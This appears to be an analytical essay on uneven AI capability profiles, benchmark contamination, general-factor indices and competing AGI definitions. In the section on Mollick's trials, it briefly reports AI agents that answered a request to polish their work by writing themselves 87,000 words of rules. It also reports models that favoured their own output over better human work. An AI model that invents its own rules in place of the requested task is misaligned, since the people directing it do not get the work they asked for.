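| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 55.8% | 22% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 47.2% | 17% | 34% |

Claude Fable 5 scored 3.6 points below the adults on BabyVision, a gap of about 14 questions. Claude Opus rose from 14.2% in version 4.5 to 81.2% in version 4.8. The likely explanations for this improvement are better visual perception, the use of code to analyse the images, and training on similar puzzles.

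Code could replace much of the visual work. A program can subtract one picture from another to find a difference, or follow a line from pixel to pixel. It can also crop and enlarge part of a picture, which only helps the model see it better. Python roughly doubled every model's ZeroBench score, adding 17 to 23 points. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level test MMMU, it added only 1.6 to 5.3 points. If Python added 23 points to Claude Fable 5's BabyVision score, as it did on ZeroBench, the model would score about 67% without it. That is well above January's best score, but the estimate is only illustrative because Python's effect varies so much between tests. ZeroBench also counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, whereas the BabyVision scores are averages over three runs.

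Chen and colleagues tested the effect of practice by training a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 new puzzles collected in the same way. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It gained 21.7 points on completing flat patterns but lost 8.8 on following lines, and its overall visual tracking score fell slightly. The researchers suggest that this training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which helps least with tracking.

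A gain of 4.8 points is far too small to explain the July scores, but commercial developers train on a much larger scale. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro, released in October, as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training across hundreds of domains. If those domains include visual puzzles, a developer could raise a model's BabyVision score without improving its vision in general. Chen and colleagues also published their questions in January, so later models may have trained on the test itself.

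There is also some evidence of real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5%. On colour perception, the scores were 37.2% and 65.4%. ByteDance's researchers published these questions in November, after both models had come out, so neither model could have trained on the published test. The differences may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had removed questions that models reliably solved. If they used GPT-5.6 Sol to decide which questions to remove, they would have kept more of the ones it found hard.

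All three explanations probably account for part of the rise on BabyVision, and the published scores can't show how much each contributed. An assessor who can run the models could separate them by testing old and new models without code on three sets of questions:

| What changed in the newer model | Published puzzles | New puzzles of the same kinds | Different tests of the same skills |
|---|---|---|---|
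| It sees better | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score |
| It has practised these kinds of puzzle | Higher score | Higher score | Little change |
| It has memorised the published answers | Higher score | Little change | Little change |
| It uses code to do the seeing | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Until someone does this, a profile should have separate rows for BabyVision without tools and BabyVision with Python, with no trend line between them. The first row tests a model and the second tests a system, so a line joining scores from different dates would mix that difference with any change over time. A leaderboard figure, such as the 68.5% that LLM Stats listed for Kimi K2.6 in June, should go in neither row until the assessor knows which tools the model had.

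In practice, the July result means that someone who wants an AI system to solve puzzles like these, and can let it run code, no longer has much reason to worry about the January scores.

### Why new tests keep finding gaps

The five models that scored between 81% and 91% on BabyVision scored between 47% and 60% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic perception. To build it, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined leading models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks and looked for where each one first went wrong. From these errors they defined ten perceptual abilities, such as counting, judging depth and locating things, and wrote 3,000 questions that each test only one ability. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60%. On average, the models did worst on questions that test whether they report things that aren't in the picture.

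Models took PerceptionBench without Python, and the abilities it tests come from a catalogue of what models get wrong, so the results don't establish that models fixed one set of weaknesses and kept the rest. An assessor would also need people's scores on the same questions before calling 57% a deficit.

A test that selects for model failures can make a shrinking gap look permanent. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 questions that people find easy, and the best model gets 950 right (all figures are invented). To keep the test challenging, they discard 900 of the questions the model got right, so it scores 50% on the remaining 100. A year later, a better model gets 975 of the original 1,000 right. Other researchers build a new test in the same way, discarding 950 of the questions this model got right, and it scores 50% on the remaining 50. The share of easy questions that models fail has halved,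 from 5% to 2.5%, but the scores on the two tests are the same.

*HumanSightBench* includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly and that models had not mastered. This selection accounts for part of the large gap between people and models. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on two sets of counting questions show the effect. It scored 62.4% on the set in PerceptionBench, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), which reprints the official scores from September. It scored 10.7% on the set in *HumanSightBench*, even with three tries at each question.

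These tests still show that basic errors persist. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of the *HumanSightBench* questions in all three attempts, though ordinary people had found all of them easy. The tests can't show how often such errors occur in everyday use, or whether the errors are becoming rarer. To measure this, an assessor should choose questions without looking at how models do on them, keep the questions private and give the whole set to each new model. The assessor should also leave in questions that every model now passes, because removing them would hide the progress.

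### How a weak ability might limit others

A weak ability can limit a stronger one in two ways. It may be a step in using the stronger ability, as reading a graph's axis is a step in interpreting the graph. Or it may be necessary for learning the stronger ability.

The first kind of limit clearly exists. Lin and colleagues could define ten perceptual abilities from failures on other benchmarks only because misperception had caused many wrong answers to questions about other things. These errors also compound. If a task requires five readings of a picture and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), assuming errors are independent.

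A misperception doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, however. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found that 29% of a leading model's correct answers to questions requiring both perception and reasoning contained a perceptual error. The model may have misread a detail that didn't matter, or reached the right answer by luck or from the wording of the question. So a good score on visual reasoning does not show that the model perceived the picture correctly. An assessor who wants to check perception should ask about the picture separately.

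*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, addresses the second kind of limit. It argues that children start with an early grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, which it calls "start-up software". Children use this to interpret whatever they meet next, so they can learn a new task from a few examples and apply what they learned in new settings. The paper argues that a system without it may reach the same score on a task, but will need far more data and fail more easily when the task changes. Its example is a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from about 924 hours of play per game, while the people it was compared with had two hours.

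The argument makes three separate predictions about AI models:

- Models that are better at early abilities should also be better at later ones.
- Models with weak early abilities should fail when someone changes a task in a way that defeats shortcuts.
- Improving an early ability should improve the later ones that depend on it.

### CoreCognition

Li, Gao and colleagues tested the first two predictions in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025). Their benchmark, CoreCognition, covers 12 concepts from developmental psychology, arranged by Piaget's stages. The early concepts include object permanence and continuity, the middle ones include perspective-taking and conservation, and the late ones include understanding intentions and using tools. The researchers tested 230 vision-language models with 11 different prompts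 each, which produced 2,530 sets of results.

The models did worse on the early abilities than on the later ones. Luo, Li and Deng reported the reverse of this benchmark's results when they argued that AI lacks core knowledge, so the actual results support their view better than their summary did. The pattern also resembles the developmental inversion in tests of theory of mind.

Larger models did better on the later abilities, but size helped much less with the early ones and sometimes not at all. On perspective-taking, larger models tended to do worse. If these trends had continued, building larger models would have widened the gap between early and later abilities.

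A model that did well on an early ability was not much more likely than others to do well on a late one. Li and colleagues conclude that models don't build later abilities on earlier ones the way children do.

Li and colleagues also altered standard items to make matched versions, a method they call "concept hacking". In an invented example, a standard item shows a road that appears to narrow with distance and asks whether it is really narrower at the far end. The altered item shows a road that does narrow. Larger models did better on the standard items but did not improve similarly on the altered ones. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models had become better at using shortcuts.

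The altered items are the strongest part of the study, because they can expose a false pass. The weak correlations are harder to interpret. When scores on a test contain a lot of random error, their correlation with anything else shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). In a hypothetical case where an early ability and a late one truly correlate at 0.6, but their tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be only 0.38. Scores close to chance are mostly noise, so abilities that nearly all models lack will correlate weakly with all the others, whether or not later abilities depend on them. Many of the 230 models also come from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 230 unrelated models would.

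Even a strong correlation couldn't show that a late ability depends on an early one, because better training data might improve both at the same time. The third prediction is more informative because testing it requires an experiment. Researchers would, for instance, train a model on object permanence alone and check whether its reasoning about machines improved more than that of a copy trained on something unrelated. Chen and colleagues' experiment included the training step but measured only performance on visual puzzles. Olmo2 learned to track situations before beliefs, which fits the argument but doesn't show that the second ability depended on the first.

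CoreCognition tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its findings about model size may not hold for late-2026 models, which differ from earlier ones in training as well as size.

### What AI's mathematical results rule out

AI's work in mathematics is the clearest counterexample to a strong version of the argument. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a system can do advanced mathematics without reliably counting objects in pictures.

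Supporters of the argument have two good replies. The first is that such a system may have learned the concept of number from text, so it would still have the early ability that mathematics depends on. This reply is plausible, but anyone who makes it gives up the idea that a system must acquire its concepts in the same order and the same way as children.

The other reply is that the argument was mainly about how efficiently a system learns and how well its knowledge transfers. Lake and colleagues compared hours of play as well as final scores, and a language model is trained on far more mathematics than any mathematician could read. A proof shows what the system can now do, but is little evidence of how much data it needed. This reply is fair, but accepting it makes the argument less useful for predicting what AI will fail to do, since developers have been able to supply the data.

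Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Both the problem and the work are in text, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so a weakness in vision has few chances to interfere. The same weakness is much more likely to limit a robot finding and gripping an object in a crowded drawer, because that task depends on vision at every step. An assessor should therefore ask whether the task depends on the weak ability, since the ability's place in a child's development is a poor guide to whether the weakness will matter.

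### Is there one underlying dimension?

An AI model that leads on one difficult benchmark is usually near the top on others, which seems odd if strengths and weaknesses are so loosely connected. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. He explained this by a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores on many tests.

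One way to look for such a dimension is to find the weighted average of the tests that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In the simplest case, where each of *n* tests correlates with every other at *r*, its share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.6 give a share of 64%. If they didn't correlate at all, the share would be 10%.

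Studies of language models have found strong general factors. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that one dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores among open models. But the number of dimensions depends on the tests and models. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the scores better than one.

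The mix of models tested affects the results as much as the choice of tests. If researchers gave tests of vocabulary, drawing and running speed to children aged 3 to 12, all three would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all of them. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlations would be much weaker. Likewise, a sample that runs from small models of 2023 to the best models of 2026 will produce a strong general factor, because the newer models had more computing power, more data and better training. Such a factor doesn't show that one ability drives all the others, and it may not help anyone choose between two of the latest models.

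### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that treats AI capability as a single dimension. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so an early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common. The method links them through models tested on both old and new benchmarks, much as a chain of exchange rates links two currencies that nobody trades directly.

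It estimates three kinds of quantity: a capability *C* for each model, a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and a slope *α* for each benchmark, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%. Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and a capability of zero does not mean that a model can do nothing.

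The difficulties come from models' scores. If every model is bad at counting objects in photographs, the method gives the counting test a high difficulty, even if a child would find it easy. A weakness that all models share is therefore counted as part of *D* and doesn't show up in any model's index. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
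| Mathematics | 50% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Programming | 45% | 65% | 85% | 40% |
| Counting objects in photographs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 95% |

The three models rank in the same order on every test, and their scores are perfectly correlated across tests, so one dimension accounts for all the differences between them. Yet every model has an uneven profile. Model C, for example, is 50 points above people in mathematics and 65 points below them in counting. Both findings can hold because the general factor describes how models differ from one another, while the profile describes how each model differs from people. Researchers looking for a general factor usually first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average score, which removes any weakness the models share.

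Models can also have strengths and weaknesses of their own, which appear as differences between their actual scores and the scores that the index predicts. PerceptionBench shows both patterns. These are the September scores reprinted in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* for six of the ten abilities:

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 76.7% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
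| Visual relations | 69.7% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| Comparison | 67.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Counting | 62.4% | 59.7% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| Combining clues from context | 60.0% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| Judging depth | 55.5% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads on five of the six, as one would expect if a single dimension mattered a lot. But Gemini 3.1 Pro trails it by 24 points on locating things and is slightly ahead on context. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 look interchangeable on average, only 1.3 points apart overall in Moonshot's July table, but their scores for visual relations differ by almost 10 points.

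Epoch found a similar pattern in a wider range of benchmarks. Its article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports one dominant dimension, general capability, and a weaker second one. Models high on the second dimension, especially Anthropic's Claude models, did better than their general capability would predict at multi-step tasks that use tools, and worse at vision and mathematics.

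### When two models tie on the index

In November 2026 Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

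The tasks all come from one organisation, and graders may prefer one model's way of writing, so the difference might be smaller elsewhere. Its direction is what we would expect from the second dimension, since research work involves many steps. Two models with the same capability should score about the same on any benchmark, so if the difference is confirmed, the index misses something that matters at work.

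None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. All six shared these weaknesses, so ranking the models against each other would not have revealed them. Epoch found them only by comparing the work with what it expects from people.

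## Judging whether an uneven system counts as generally intelligent

Two assessors can agree on every score in a capability profile and still disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent, because the verdict also depends on which abilities they count and how they combine the scores. The rule for combining scores matters most for uneven systems, because a system that scores the same on everything gets the same result from any kind of average.

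### The ten-domain definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychometric map of human abilities. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
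|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. The Center for AI Safety's website for the definition, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed these two totals in August 2026, but neither is for a late-2026 model.

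Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and the choice affects the total. Three of the ten domains concern memory, and merging them into one equally weighted domain would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65%. The abilities measured in children's tests carry little weight. Understanding other minds is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, and noticing an implausible event in a video is a small part of visual processing.

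Strengths cannot offset weaknesses at the official threshold of 100%, because each domain is worth at most 10 points and a system needs full marks in every domain to reach it. Strengths can offset weaknesses if someone sets a lower threshold or treats the total as a measure of progress. For example, a system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store new memories would score 90%.

### How far strengths may offset weaknesses

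Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because a severe weakness in one ability can hold back the whole system. He replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean, in which an exponent *p* sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, it is

M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score.

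Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a system scores 100% in mathematics and general knowledge, 95% in reading, 90% in reasoning and 20% in counting objects in photographs.

| Rule | Exponent | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | (100 + 100 + 95 + 90 + 20) / 5 | 81% | Pass |
| Geometric mean | 0 | Fifth root of 1 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 70% | Fail |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 5 / (1 + 1 + 1.05 + 1.11 + 5) | 55% | Fail |
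| Minimum | −∞ | Lowest score | 20% | Fail |

A system that scored 82% on everything would pass under all four rules, though its average is only one point higher.

The rules also differ in how weak a system can be in one domain and still pass. If the pass mark is 90% and a system has full marks in nine of ten domains, it can score zero in the tenth and still pass under the arithmetic mean. It needs at least 35% in the tenth under the geometric mean (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), 47% under the harmonic mean, and 90% under the minimum.

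Fourati averages the results for every value of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. These figures show how uneven the two profiles are, but they depend on how he handles scores of zero. GPT-5 has a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces any zero with a tiny constant to keep the result from falling to zero. On the profile above, a constant of one millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while a constant of one hundredth gives 39%. An assessor who decided that the memory tests can't be used to distinguish 0% from 1% would use the larger constant and more than double the result.

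He also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The similarity is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. For example, we can't infer anything about Claude Fable 5's long-term memory from its later score of 89.2% on the same puzzles.

The generalized mean is better at showing which improvement would matter. Fourati simulates a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%. This adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean of the profile above but raises the geometric mean from about 15% to 54%. Developers who wanted to raise the geometric mean would work on the worst weakness first.

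Fourati rejects the minimum score as a practical measure because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. The minimum is also very sensitive to chance. Suppose a system's true score is 92% on each of ten tests, and each measured score is typically off by 3 points. Its lowest measured score will be about 87% on average, and it has only a 5% chance of meeting a 90% standard on all ten. Anyone who uses the minimum therefore has to allow for measurement error, or a system whose true scores meet the standard will usually fail.

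### The case that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) conclude that current language models are generally intelligent. They start from the view that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They hold that no test sets a clear boundary and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". But people can still recognise clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

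Their best argument is that fairness requires judging AI by the standard we apply to people. We credit other people with general intelligence after some conversation and a little evidence of problem-solving, and we don't require them to be good at everything. An article by Johnson for the University of California lists what they think general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert work in several fields, and revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. In their view, the best models had already reached the first two. They argue that hallucinations don't disqualify a model, because people also confidently assert false memories.

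Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen, Belkin and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement of a body as human-centred bias. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. A big enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters what produced the answers. Will Conner thought a generally intelligent system might need to form its own goals. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that Chen, Belkin and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The complaint is fair, because any ordinary person has general intelligence, while many people use "AGI" for a milestone well beyond that.

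General intelligence can have clear cases without an exact boundary, just as some people are clearly tall even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. But height is a single scale, whereas an uneven system resembles a person in some abilities and falls far short in others. Moving the boundary doesn't settle whether such a system counts, because someone still has to decide how to combine the abilities. Clear cases like humans and calculators are little help with that decision.

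The word "almost" leaves the same decision open. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that making such a claim precise requires stating a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. One of the paper's measures is the highest score that a system reaches on all but at most a share δ of the tasks. If δ is 5%, a system that fails only at counting objects in photographs would pass in an office where 3% of the tasks require such counting, but not in a warehouse where 20% do (both workplace figures are illustrative).

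Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it comes with no stated set of tasks. He makes a similar complaint about "human-level", because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Neither complaint rules out a definition with a stated set of tasks and a stated comparison group.

### AGI as a floor

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, keeps the term AGI but defines it in stages instead of by a single threshold. It rates how well a system performs separately from how general it is. It places the leading language models of the time in the first stage, "Emerging AGI". A later stage, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

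Morris and colleagues, who devised the jaggedness index, treat a system's AGI level as a floor of general ability with peaks above it. An excellent mathematics score therefore raises a peak but not the floor. This approach suits uneven systems because it separates general ability from exceptional strengths, which an average would combine. It also allows a system to be human-level without being humanlike. They present this as their own opinion, not company policy, and accept that jaggedness may be temporary.

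However, they give no formula for the floor, and their reference to "lagging valleys" of performance makes it unclear whether one very weak ability would lower it. If it would, the floor is the system's worst result, which determines its level. Otherwise, the definition needs limits on how many valleys a system may have and how deep they may be.

DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 comes closer to a measurable floor. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The framework covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. After comparing a system with a sample of adults, an assessor might find one of three profiles:

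- The system is below the median person in at least one faculty, so it will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
- It is above the median in all ten, so it will probably do well in many real-world settings.
- It is at the 99th percentile in all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample across the board.

Burnell and colleagues do not call any of these AGI, but they say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty clearly fails to match the generality of human intelligence.

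Most people would not meet that standard. If people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 (an illustrative figure), only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one in a thousand would be. Yet the people who fall short are generally intelligent too. A defender can reply that the framework compares a system with humanity's range of abilities, and doesn't test whether an individual is intelligent. This is a reasonable aim, but "matches the median person in everything" doesn't describe a typical person.

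A minimum score for each faculty stops strength in one from making up for weakness in another, but a system can still fail at counting and score well on perception overall. An assessor who cares about a basic ability should set a separate minimum for it.

The missing tests are the more immediate obstacle. Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to get researchers to build them.

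### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

The newest of these verdicts came in November 2026 from Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts an AI as AGI if it equals most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. By that standard, he calls the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

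Mollick tried the model on deliberately varied work. It turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, after reading the code of the two programs that control the keyboard. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to find upcoming park and water projects. It proposed to report these projects to equipment sellers. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had submitted the plan. But he stopped the experiment before the model tried to run the business, so the experiment shows only that the model could produce a good plan.

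The weaknesses Mollick found differ from miscounting. He asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but noticed none of them itself. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, describes another case, in which Mollick had the model direct a group of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days. When he asked them to stop making new worlds and polish the ones they had, they wrote themselves 87,000 words of rules.

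One person ran these trials, without a comparison group or a scoring scheme. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) found them convincing but could not afford to repeat them. The trials do fit Epoch's finding that models tend to stick with their first attempts.

Mollick's definition is lenient in one way, since a system could fail nearly half of all tasks and still do "most" of them. He still hesitates, because many of the gaps he sees are within tasks that the model otherwise does at an expert level. A profile with one row per task would miss those gaps if it recorded only whether the model finished. It would need separate rows for judging the quality of its own work and deciding when to stop.

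### Learning as the test of intelligence

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, doubts that a list of achievements is the right test. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents her view through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she thinks this popular story is the wrong one for current AI. In the stone soup story, travellers claim to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply the real ingredients. The comparison suggests that much of a model's apparent intelligence comes from the people whose work went into it.

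The digital child represents a different goal. Gopnik, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), writes that a truly intelligent computer should be able to learn about the world as a child does, as well as talk about it like an adult. Her group tested this with on-screen machines that lit up when someone put certain combinations of blocks on them. Four-year-olds and AI models had to work out how each machine operated. Results from the 2023 models don't show what current models can do, but the design is still useful because the experimenters invented the machines, so a test-taker has to find the rule from evidence and can't look it up in what other people have written.

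Gopnik also thinks that children are more than unfinished adults. According to a summary from the podcast Mindscape, she holds that children explore while adults exploit what they already know. If she is right, children's tasks shouldn't be used only as easier versions of adult exams. They may measure an ability to explore that adult exams miss, and a model could score at an adult level in every domain without having it. The ten-domain definition covers part of this ability, under inferring rules from feedback and storing new memories, but it has no separate domain for deciding what to investigate.

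In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also put learning first, but they would drop generality altogether. They argue that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

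Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but "general" does not ordinarily mean "good at every possible problem". A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses, but not all of them. Their objection that human-centred definitions contradict themselves is therefore mostly about the word "general".

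Their positive proposal is more useful, because a system that learned quickly could close its own gaps, but it still leaves the problem of how to combine abilities. A system might learn a new programming language in minutes and fail to learn to count objects after a million examples, so learning speed can be uneven too. Requiring "anything important" also means judging a system by its weakest ability on a list that somebody has to write.

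### What unevenness does and doesn't refute

The argument from jaggedness is that real systems' abilities don't improve together, so no point on a single scale can mark where general intelligence begins.

The argument succeeds against an average with a pass mark below 100%. The invented system that scored 81% passed despite getting four out of five counting questions wrong, and a system could score 90% on the ten-domain definition without being able to form any new memories. Such an average can be a useful summary, but passing it is not enough to show that a system has the breadth of a person's abilities.

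The argument fails against the definition "at least human level at everything". Under that definition, a system that is below human level at anything is not generally intelligent, however strong its other abilities are. Jaggedness does show that systems may be far from meeting this standard, and that a system will probably be far above people in many abilities by the time its weakest one catches up. Critics can fairly call the standard too strict, especially if few individual people would meet it, but a strict standard can still be coherent.

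Some disagreements about AGI arise because the definitions measure different things, not because abilities are uneven. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition and one sceptical position.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
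|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Ability to replace paid labour | Undecided without evidence about labour |
| Position on a ladder of levels | Not supported |
| Profile on psychological tests | Not supported |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not supported |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague | Refuses to give a verdict |

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may have changed since. The table still shows why new test results seldom end the argument, since a better mathematics score is relevant to the first row but matters little for the fifth.

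A verdict is worth arguing about only if the assessor states the list of abilities, the comparison group, the rule for combining scores and the pass mark. The assessor should also try a second rule for combining scores. If the verdict changes, as it did for the invented profile, the assessor should report that it depends on the choice of rule.

### Do children's tasks belong in the definition?

The argument for including them is that nearly every adult can count a handful of objects and knows that a hidden toy still exists, so a system that can't do these things doesn't match people in general. But a blind person can't count the objects in a photograph either, and blind people are still generally intelligent. Johnson reports a similar argument from Chen, Belkin and colleagues about the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence. David Duffy, another commenter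 on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits stop anyone from being generally intelligent.

These examples show that no single ability on the usual lists is necessary for general intelligence, but they don't show that AGI definitions should drop those abilities. A blind adult could not get full marks under the ten-domain definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to describe an AI that matches a typical educated adult, so using it to decide which people are intelligent is a misuse.

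Human impairments suggest a way to decide which gaps are serious. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, and Burnell and colleagues note that an intelligent system may not need every sense. A blind person lacks one source of information but can count coins by touch, so their understanding of number is intact. An assessor can check whether a model's understanding is intact by giving it the same problem in another form.

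| Gap | Another form of the problem | What a second failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a photograph | List each object's position in text | The trouble is with counting as well as sight |
| Noticing that a hidden object has vanished | Describe the events in words | The system doesn't expect objects to persist |
| Working out what somebody believes | Replace the written story with a game | Unfamiliar wording is not the only problem |
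| Remembering last week's instructions | Let the system keep notes | It can't retain what it learns even with help |

A gap that disappears in the second form of the task resembles blindness, and it is a poor reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent, though it can still make the system unsuitable for work such as stocktaking. A gap that persists in every form is more serious, particularly if it affects learning, because a system that can't learn can't make up for its other weaknesses.

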